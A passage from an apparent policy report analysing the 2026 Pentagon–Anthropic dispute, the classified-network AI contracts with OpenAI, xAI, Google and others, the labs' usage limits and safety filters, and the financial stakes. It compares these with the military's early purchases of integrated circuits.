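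Other measures went well beyond that. Trump's order deprived Anthropic of civilian customers who had no complaint about its terms. Hegseth's ban extended to companies' private business, and he had threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused a contract. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they remained in force, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the maximum value of its prototype agreement with the Pentagon.

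The courts' disagreement about motive matters less for state direction than for the First Amendment. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic for arguing in public, and another lab might avoid punishment by refusing quietly. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the refusal itself was enough to justify exclusion, and the next lab would be even less free to refuse.

### State direction in the dispute

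Investors and commercial customers still paid for Anthropic's models after the dispute began, and the company launched Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. But some of those customers were government contractors, so officials could threaten far more of Anthropic's income than the Pentagon provided.

Hegseth demanded wider rights to use Claude but did not tell Anthropic what to build next. However, the D.C. Circuit counted restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model as part of the risk. A lab that wants Pentagon business now has a legal reason to consider whether the department will object to how it trains its models. This narrows the difference between setting conditions of use and setting technical goals.

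The government tried to impose the conditions of use. After months of bargaining, it issued an ultimatum and was willing to consider forcing Anthropic to accept them. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the government as a customer.

Anthropic showed that a lab can refuse the Pentagon, but the government punished it for refusing. The punishment is much stronger evidence of state direction than anything in the earlier deals. Lin's ruling removed some of it, and the full D.C. Circuit may yet remove more. But a lab deciding whether to refuse next time would have to expect months of litigation that it might lose.

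There is no public evidence that the dispute made Anthropic train or release a model sooner. The two sides were arguing over how the military could use Claude, and Hegseth's deadline was for Anthropic to sign an agreement.

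## OpenAI, xAI, Google and others on classified networks

Between late February and late April 2026, three of Anthropic's rivals agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI signed just before the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI signed the same day as the punishment, and Google signed two months later. All three accepted some version of the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had refused, though OpenAI and Google also obtained written limits.

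### xAI goes first

News of xAI's agreement came out on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Until then Claude had been the only model on the military's most sensitive systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard of "all lawful use."

Grok could not replace Claude immediately. Defense officials admitted that the switch would be very difficult, and it was unclear how long it would take or whether Grok could do everything Claude did. But the agreement was useful to Hegseth even before Grok handled any classified material, because he could tell Amodei that another lab had accepted his terms.

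The Pentagon was also speeding up its talks with Google and OpenAI. One source told Axios that the Pentagon had approached OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but that the two sides were "not close to getting a deal". Officials insisted that both companies would have to accept the same standard as xAI, and OpenAI signed a deal four days later.

### OpenAI's agreement of February 27

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal late on the Friday that Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI wrote the next day that it had previously stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. It had been preparing them for some time, and had agreed to an expanded version of its 2025 contract on February 6. But it was "not close" to a deal on Monday, which left very little time to settle the details by Friday. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed", as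 The Intercept recalled.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems that score citizens. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

The contract wording OpenAI published restricts less than the company's red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No law forbids autonomous weapons, so this mostly repeats a limit the Pentagon has set for itself and can rewrite. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published clauses, the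 only policy with a date is the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control has no date, and this became more important in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

OpenAI relies at least as much on technical controls. It agreed to supply its models only through the cloud and to run its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers that it can update. It also said that OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay "in the loop", and that it would not supply models without safety training or put any model on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as one inside a drone). If these controls work as OpenAI describes, it can see what users ask its models on classified networks and block requests. Anthropic could do neither with Claude on those networks.

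OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so a cloud-only deployment rules out such weapons. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep flying after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a reliable data link or for headquarters software that chooses targets and passes them to other machines.

### The surveillance amendment

On March 2, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced additional wording under which the system "shall not" be used intentionally to spy on Americans at home. The Pentagon agreed that this ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data it has bought. It also said that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

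The February version would probably have allowed an analyst to match phones at a foreign consulate in Chicago to names, because it barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as judged by existing law. The March version expressly covers purchased data, and an analyst at an intelligence agency could not use the system at all. But an analyst elsewhere in the military could say that the search targeted the consulate and picked up Americans by accident, so it did not deliberately track them. Warren later asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts allow this kind of "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

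### Engineers and a blacked-out section

A contract amendment dated February 27, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, lets OpenAI send engineers to "warfighting support settings". These include the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations around the world. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but under the amendment the engineers' job is to help government employees install and use the system. They could do both, but people whose job is to make a deployment succeed are poorly placed to inspect it. OpenAI says cleared safety researchers will also be involved.

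The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI's staff see what soldiers ask the model, whom they may tell about a violation, or what happens when a classifier blocks an order. xAI's released papers have no such section, but they don't include its contract for classified networks.

### Google's softer wording

Google's agreement, which The Information first reported in late April, covers "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). PYMNTS quotes a clause under which the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control".

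This wording goes further than OpenAI's published text because it expressly mentions target selection. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the condition about human oversight seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the Pentagon could run a mass surveillance program as long as people supervised it properly. The agreement also gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

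The larger difference is that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its own at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight.

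In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The Pentagon still signed the classified deal with Google two months later.

### Seven companies, then eight

On the morning of May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with seven companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Reflection. According to Breaking Defense, Emil Michael's office posted hours later that Oracle had joined. Early stories such as *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) therefore list seven companies. The Pentagon later updated its release to eight.

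The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but they do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply leading models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the computing that models run on, and Nvidia makes chips and publishes open-weight models. Reflection had not publicly released a model by July, when Warren wrote to the Pentagon and asked why it had chosen the company.

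A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies in the announcement were already under contract, while others were still working out the details. The department gave no date for putting any of the models on the networks.

### Comparing the limits

Public information about the terms varies greatly from one company to the next. The table includes Anthropic's earlier terms for comparison.

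| Company | Known limits on use | Control of safety filters |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | None beyond the law | Not public |
| OpenAI | No deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI says it has full discretion |
| Google | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons unless people oversee it appropriately | Google reportedly must adjust them on request |
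| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | The Pentagon announced only "lawful operational use" | Not public |
| Nvidia, Reflection | The Pentagon announced only "lawful operational use" | Not public, but a user who holds a model's open weights can retrain it |
| Anthropic (earlier terms) | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic could not block requests on classified systems |

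OpenAI has the strongest case that it can enforce its limits. It could treat a violation as a breach and end the contract, and its classifiers might stop a forbidden request before the model answered. Google could cite its clause in a dispute, but critics doubt that the wording binds the Pentagon, and Google's duty to adjust its filters weakens the technical protection.

A lab also has to learn of a violation before it can enforce a contractual limit. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. OpenAI's arrangement is supposed to let it know about such uses, but the text that would show whether it does is probably in the section the government blacked out.

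OpenAI's control over its filters may also put the company in legal danger. The federal appeals court in Washington counted the restrictions built into Claude as part of the risk when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September. If an OpenAI classifier blocked a lawful order in wartime, the Pentagon could make a similar argument about OpenAI.

### Moving classified work off Claude

The Pentagon signed new suppliers much faster than it could remove Anthropic. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products the military was using in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some units moved sooner. A Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform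 for intelligence and targeting, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

Scientific American explained that the work was slow because technicians had to remove Claude separately from each of the many programs that used it, and every replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. An expert quoted in the article called software changes in the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Staff also had to learn how the new models behaved. Each model makes different kinds of mistakes, so an analyst who knows when to distrust Claude may not notice when Grok is wrong.

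Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10, including everything on Maven, which had switched months earlier. He expected to finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). That would be a few weeks after the 180-day deadline the department had set in March.

On October 11 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the military was by then using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that application developers could choose among them. Sankar knows Maven well, but Maven had moved off Claude long before, so his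 remark is weaker evidence about the last 10 percent. He also has a product to sell, and told viewers that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. The military had probably finished or nearly finished replacing Claude by that point. It is less clear what became of Mythos, the Anthropic model that the NSA had begun using in April.

Michael praised the replacements, saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". But he had led the break with Anthropic, and he cited no test results. An official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with it took four hours on government systems. That complaint was mainly about GenAI.mil, which the official could not connect to an email inbox or other software, so it is weak evidence about the classified models.

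Vincent describes the new chatbots on GenAI.mil as tuned for government use. It is harder to tell how far the labs have altered the models on classified networks, because the government redacted the passage on "Mission Models" in OpenAI's February amendment. OpenAI says it does not supply models with the "guardrails off".

### Whether the rivals undercut Anthropic

Anthropic began the year in a strong bargaining position because the Pentagon had no other model on its most sensitive networks. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defense leaders realizing how indispensable the company was and how exposed they would be without it. In May, Michael said on television that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

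Beyond spreading the risk, some officials hoped the May deals would "push Anthropic to drop its reservations" about the lawful-use standard, according to a New York Times report quoted in Warren's July letter. The timing fits that account, since the Pentagon sped up its talks with the other labs while it was threatening Anthropic. Around the time the dispute was heading to court, Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, according to SecurityWeek, though Google's deal was not reported until late April.

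The rivals' contracts weakened Anthropic's position only gradually. On March 4, with xAI and OpenAI already signed, Michael was still sending Amodei contract wording and telling him they were close. Signing a rival did not put a working replacement into Maven, and the Pentagon needed Claude until it had one. Each system that then moved to another model made Anthropic easier to replace, but the company never accepted the clause.

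OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon also accepted some written limits in its agreement with OpenAI. Michael had complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its model, yet within days of signing with OpenAI the department agreed to a restriction on tracking Americans with purchased data. The two limits may not be equivalent. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms that it refused Anthropic, and the answer would help show whether the dispute was about the wording.

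The order of signing may explain some of the differences in terms. OpenAI negotiated while the Pentagon was losing its main supplier, and it got an amendment three days after signing. Google signed when the department already had two replacements, and reportedly got less control over its filters. Google may have asked for less, but a lab that signs after several competitors has little to bargain with, and the Pentagon now has a permanent interest in keeping several suppliers available.

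### Congress

Voters have little chance of judging these terms unless Congress obtains them. On July 6 Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements, including changes proposed during negotiations. She asked whether the terms were identical, how xAI's February contract differed from the May ones, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. She also asked how the department compares the accuracy of competing models and whether it uses AI to select targets.

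Warren set a deadline of July 20 for a reply, though a single senator cannot compel one. She had also written in March, and complained that the Pentagon had answered earlier congressional requests with no details beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". The papers The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit settle few of her questions, because they include only OpenAI's classified agreement and the government removed the most relevant parts.

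Congress usually sets rules for the Pentagon in the annual defense authorization act. The act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025, before xAI, OpenAI or Google had signed contracts for classified work. In late April 2026, Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI, according to Axios. Committees in both chambers were due to work on the next act that summer, and outside groups hoped to add safeguards to it.

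Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, wanted more openness about the labs' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, proposed that Congress verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. It also wanted a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, to give the person approving an attack at least a few seconds to think.

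Sankar's account of Maven suggests that five seconds may be too low a minimum. He said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. That leaves about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar insists that AI is not picking the targets, and planning a strike is not the same as giving final approval for it. But a planner working at that speed could comply with the proposed rule and still have no time to check the intelligence behind each target.

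### Who set the terms

The May announcement did not disclose what the Pentagon would pay, "if anything", as Breaking Defense put it. According to the department's release, the companies "will provide resources" for the deployment, so they may bear some of the cost. There is no sign that public money from these agreements pays to train the labs' general models.

The Pentagon has the most influence over technical goals at Google, because Google must reportedly change its safety settings when the government asks, which lets officials alter how a finished system behaves. Nothing public suggests that this requirement covers the version of Gemini everyone else uses, or that it lets officials choose what Google trains next.

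The Pentagon largely got the conditions of use it wanted. It insisted on lawful use as the starting point for every lab, and the labs bargained over exceptions and safeguards. OpenAI won more of these than Google did, as far as is publicly known.

Labs can still refuse particular projects. Google left the drone contest without any known penalty and kept its place among the Pentagon's suppliers. Refusing the lawful-use standard itself is harder, because every lab that signed after February 27 had seen what happened to Anthropic. xAI had signed earlier, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain the rivals' choices.

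The threat to Anthropic clearly sped up the contracts. OpenAI's deal comes closest of these cases to a lab hurrying at the government's request, and Altman's description supports that reading. But OpenAI was hurrying to deploy models it had already built. No public evidence shows that OpenAI, xAI or Google trained a model sooner or cut safety testing short to get onto the classified networks.

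## How much money is involved

Each of the four prototype agreements of 2025 has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than $100 million on computing every day. Any financial influence the Pentagon has over a frontier lab must therefore come mostly from the prospect of later sales or the threat of losing other customers.

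### The ceilings beside the labs' accounts

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to check because the company filed an S-1, the registration statement that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added its third-quarter results in November. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 comes to about $35.3 billion. It spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of about $25 billion a year.

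The figures for the other labs are older or less exact. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, and CNBC reported in early 2026 that the company planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $403 billion in revenue and $91 billion in capital spending for 2025. Bloomberg reported in June 2025, a month before xAI's award, that xAI expected $500 million in revenue that year and was using up about $1 billion in cash a month. Meta has no prototype agreement.

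| Lab | Revenue | $100 million as a share of it | Computing or other spending | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $35.3 billion (year to September 2026) | 0.3% | $25 billion a year on computing (2026 pace) | 0.4% |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion (2025) | 0.8% | About $120 billion a year on computing (planned average to 2030) | 0.1% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $403 billion (2025) | 0.02% | $91 billion in capital spending (2025) | 0.1% |
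| xAI | $0.5 billion (forecast for 2025) | 20% | $12 billion a year in cash used (mid-2025 pace) | 0.8% |

The exception is xAI, for which the full $100 million would have been a fifth of a year's sales. But xAI depended on investors' money and was using up cash so fast that $100 million would have lasted about three days. SpaceX has since taken it over, and raised $75 billion in a public share sale in June 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, which may pay it up to $45 billion through May 2029, according to a table by the investment firm InterCapital. That is 225 times the ceiling of xAI's Pentagon agreement, so xAI's owner has far more to gain from a rival lab's growth than from the prototype work.

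These shares are correct only if the Pentagon pays the full ceiling, but it committed just under $2 million to each lab at signing. That $2 million would run Anthropic's computers for 27 minutes at the company's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

The ceiling has also shrunk relative to the labs. It would have been 2.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, the year the company signed, and is now about an eighth of that share. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has $131 billion on hand, which would earn $100 million in under ten days at 3 percent interest. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, so enforcing its rules on ordinary customers could cost it far more than losing the prototype agreement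 did.

### Sales outside the agreements

The prototype agreements leave out much of what the government buys. When Anthropic sued in March 2026, its head of public-sector sales, Thiyagu Ramasamy, swore that the company expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. It had expected more than $500 million a year from the whole public sector. Reuters collected these figures, and The Standard published them in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

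The Pentagon figure is one and a half times the yearly average of the prototype agreement, Anthropic's best-known military deal. But it was only about 0.8 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had just passed $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). The public sector as a whole made up less than 3 percent.

Ramasamy was more optimistic about the future. Public-sector revenue had quadrupled, on an annualized basis, between December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic projected that it would reach several billion dollars within five years. But Anthropic made this forecast while trying to show a judge how much it stood to lose, and its commercial revenue has grown even faster than its executives expected public-sector revenue to grow.

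Money that reaches the labs through other companies is harder to trace. In 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract with a ceiling of $9 billion. Both cover far more than language models, so their ceilings don't show how much might go to a lab. According to Anthropic's S-1, no single customer supplied more than 10 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This is only a loose check, because an agency that uses Claude through Palantir or Amazon may not appear in Anthropic's accounts as a customer.

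Secret spending could be larger. The government reported spending about $106 billion on intelligence in fiscal 2024 but published only totals. One percent of that would exceed the combined ceilings of all four prototype agreements. No public evidence suggests that intelligence agencies spend that much on language models, and even $1 billion a year, split among several labs, would be a minor source of income for each lab.

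Most of the Pentagon's published AI budget would go to companies that build unmanned vehicles rather than to the frontier labs. In its fiscal 2026 request, the department gave autonomy its own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for unmanned aircraft, and much of the rest was for unmanned boats, submarines and ground vehicles. The whole $13.4 billion is less than Anthropic alone spent on computing in nine months of 2026. But it is about as much as OpenAI earned in 2025, so the Pentagon could become an important customer if it spent the money on frontier models instead.

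### What the ban threatened

A government ban can cost a lab much more revenue than the government's own purchases bring in. In a declaration reprinted at length in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated the loss under two readings of the ban. If customers thought they only had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk. If they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts, Anthropic could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar companies. Rao weighed how likely each kind of customer was to adopt the broader reading and estimated a possible loss of "multiple billions of dollars".

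Anthropic had already begun to lose business. The partner that dropped Claude for its work with the Food and Drug Administration had been expected to bring in more than $100 million, according to Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith. Negotiations over about $180 million in business with financial institutions had run into trouble. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one because of the "situation" with the Pentagon. Banks do not need the Pentagon's permission to use Claude, yet the affected business in finance alone was worth about as much as the ceiling of the prototype agreement.

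Rao was more worried about investors. By March 2026 Anthropic had earned just over $5 billion in total and raised more than $60 billion from outside. If investors lost confidence, Anthropic would have to pay more for capital and could afford less computing. Its next models would then fall behind its rivals', and it would lose customers, which would make investors still more cautious. Rao also swore that, according to a major investor, the Pentagon had contacted several of that investor's portfolio companies to ask about their use of Claude. This account is second-hand, but such inquiries would worry a company even without a threat.

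Anthropic had reason to play down the danger when talking to customers, whom it wanted to keep, and to stress it in court, where it had to show serious harm to get an emergency order. On March 5, four days before Anthropic sued, its chief executive assured customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected and that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (Amodei (2026)). Rao then told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions. Both statements can be true, because customers may avoid a supplier they are legally free to use.

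### Growth during the dispute

Anthropic's revenue grew after the ban, and the collapse that Rao feared did not happen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) reports that by April 6, five weeks after the ban, annualized revenue had passed $30 billion and more than 1,000 businesses were spending at least $1 million a year on Claude, double the number at the end of February. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $65 billion in July and $80 billion by the end of October.

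Investors also stayed with Anthropic. In February, two weeks before the ban, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In May, while the Pentagon was still excluding it, it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

The ban could have cost Anthropic billions in sales, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. Judge Lin's March 26 order lifted the broadest measures after four weeks, and more customers might have left if those measures had stayed in force. But Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by more than $10 billion between March 3 and April 6, mostly while the measures applied. In April, the appeals court thought the likely harm was financial and fairly contained, and that view has held up better than Rao's forecast.

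Anthropic's results weakened later in the year, and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The dispute does not seem to have been the main cause. Anthropic lost $567 million in the third quarter and spent $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which cost more than its usual supply. It probably paid extra because it was short of capacity, in which case losing a customer would hurt it less if others were waiting.

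Anthropic still warned investors in its S-1 that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning is weak evidence of how large the damage will be, because companies list almost every imaginable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list takes up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages.

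### When the military bought nearly every chip

Integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of silicon, show how much influence a military buyer can have when it makes up most of the market. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented them in 1958 and 1959. Makers of civilian electronics could get the same results more cheaply with separate transistors, but designers of missiles and spacecraft cared more about weight and reliability than price. Texas Instruments sold chips for the guidance computer of the Minuteman II nuclear missile, and Fairchild sold them for the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon.

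John Tilton, an economist, compiled the figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The last column follows from his totals.

| Year | US output | Average price per chip | Share bought for defense and space | Bought by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | None |
| 1963 | $16 million | $31.60 | 94% | $1 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% | $6 million |
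| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% | $70 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | $3.32 | 43% | $130 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $197 million |

Government purchases of chips grew from $4 million to about $115 million a year, but civilian demand grew faster once chips were cheap. Early military orders helped lower prices because manufacturers learned to waste fewer chips as they made more. Companies also pursued civilian buyers on their own initiative. Fairchild paid for most of its own research and sometimes sold chips to civilian customers below cost, expecting higher volume to bring its costs down.

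In 1962 a chip company that ignored the military's requirements had almost nobody to sell to, so the government could influence what the industry made, and how soon, by setting specifications and paying high prices. By 1968 a company could build a business on selling chips for computers and other civilian equipment, though the government was still a very large customer.

No frontier lab has ever depended on government money as much as the chip makers did in 1962. Even if the government had paid the full ceiling of the prototype agreement, the money would have made up about 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The government's share of the chip market was still 37 percent in 1968, after six years of decline.

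Defense spending may still steer the development of products that only the government wants. Nobody else buys Claude Gov, and a language model trained on radar records of hostile drones would have few civilian uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are most or all of the market for such products, as they were for early chips, so they can decide what a lab builds even if their budget is fairly small. They have much less power over the general models that the labs adapt to make these products.

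### Why a small customer can still matter

The labs appear to value access to government more than immediate income. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration announced that federal agencies could buy ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency, Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents. These introductory prices did not cover costs. The labs presumably hope that officials will come to depend on their models and pay more later, or that government use will reassure other customers.

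The value of the prestige is hard to estimate. Some customers paused contracts in March 2026, which shows that the Pentagon's disapproval can affect a lab's private business. There is much less public evidence that its approval wins a lab new customers, and Anthropic's growth without that approval suggests that most businesses choose a model for other reasons.

Fear of exclusion better explains the government's influence, and some labs have more to lose than Anthropic did. Google sells the Pentagon cloud services as well as Gemini. SpaceX launches military satellites, and in 2025 the Space Force gave it launch work worth an expected $5.9 billion, almost 30 times the ceiling on xAI's agreement. Officials have not publicly threatened that business over AI, but a company with billions of dollars in other government contracts has more reason to avoid a dispute. OpenAI has less government business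 to lose, but it had confidentially submitted its own S-1 by June 2026 and would not want to explain a dispute like Anthropic's to new shareholders.

The government can also affect a lab's income without buying anything. Export controls, for example, can close foreign markets, which are worth far more to a lab than the Pentagon's orders. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June 2026 to argue against an export control. A lab negotiating with the Pentagon has to deal with the same administration over such rules, even if no official connects the two.

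Anthropic's experience limits this argument. It lost the Pentagon's business, faced a wider ban for four weeks and still multiplied its revenue, so a lab with a popular model can survive exclusion. A lab with slower growth or less cash might not, and executives deciding whether to refuse cannot be sure in advance whether their lab would survive. Fear of exclusion also affects the contracts a lab signs more than the models it trains, since the government used its threats to get contract terms.

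The labs' other financial obligations put far more pressure on them to move fast than their defense contracts do. Sacra reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, most of it over many years, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That $69.8 billion is almost twice Anthropic's revenue for the previous twelve months and about 700 times what the prototype agreement could pay in a year. Anthropic has to keep selling more or raising more money to meet those bills, whether or not the Pentagon buys from it again.

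## What the cases share, where they differ, and who is steering whom

Between 2024 and 2026 the Pentagon gained much more control over how it may use the labs' models. It gained far less control over what the labs train, and its contracts have not visibly changed how fast they train it. In the table, "no known change" means that no public evidence shows a change in the pace of development. The pace could have changed without public evidence, because the government has kept much of the paperwork secret.

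| Case | Who pays? | Who sets the technical goals? | Who sets the conditions of use? | Who can refuse? | Does the pace change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through Palantir, and Claude Gov | Agencies pay for use; Anthropic paid for the models | Anthropic, with agencies' feedback on Claude Gov | Anthropic, after bargaining | Both sides, until 2026 | No known change |
| Meta's Llama | Meta; the Pentagon pays contractors to adapt it | Meta; contractors for adapted versions | Meta, which can do little to enforce them | Meta could have, but cannot recall the weights | No known change |
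| Meta and Anduril's headsets | The companies, then partly the Army | Largely the Army | Not public | Meta could have stayed out | Probably faster, for headsets |
| OpenAI and Anduril's drone defense | Not public | The two companies, for a military task | OpenAI | OpenAI | No known change |
| The 2025 prototype agreements | The Pentagon, about $2 million each at signing | The labs, though the Pentagon may supply tests and sought fewer refusals | The two sides bargained | Labs could stay out, as Meta did | No known change |
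| Google on GenAI.mil | The Pentagon pays for use; Google pays for Gemini | Google | The Pentagon, for its own staff | Google, at some risk by 2026 | Faster adoption only |
| The break with Anthropic | Investors and other customers | Anthropic | The Pentagon tried to impose them | Anthropic refused, and the government punished it | No known change |
| The 2026 classified agreements | Not public | The labs; Google reportedly adjusts its filters on request | The Pentagon, with some negotiated limits | Labs can decline projects, but rejecting the basic terms is risky | Faster contracts only |

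Private money funded the general models throughout, but control over their conditions of use moved from the labs to the Pentagon. In 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each wrote its own usage policy and chose when to relax it. By February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing four labs to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The labs could still bargain, but they now had to negotiate exceptions to the Pentagon's standard.

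Officials had the most say over the technical goals of products that hardly anyone else buys, such as soldiers' headsets and Claude Gov. They had little influence over Llama or Gemini, which Meta and Google built for a huge civilian market.

### Directing use and directing development

A government directs AI development when it influences what a lab trains, how the lab tests it, or when the lab releases it. The Pentagon could win the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose without changing the timing of any training run, just as an army that buys trucks can decide where to drive them without deciding what the manufacturer designs next.

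A customer who wants fewer refusals may need a differently trained model, so the Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" concerned training as well as use.

So far the labs have mostly kept such changes out of their public products by making separate versions, such as Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil that Vincent describes. Separate versions cost money to maintain, and a lab could save that money by training its general model to suit the Pentagon. Officials would then influence the model everyone uses. No lab is known to have done this.

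### Evidence on pace

No defense contract is publicly known to have made a lab start a training run early, move up a release or cut a safety test short. OpenAI came closest when it rushed to sign its classified agreement, but it had already built the models.

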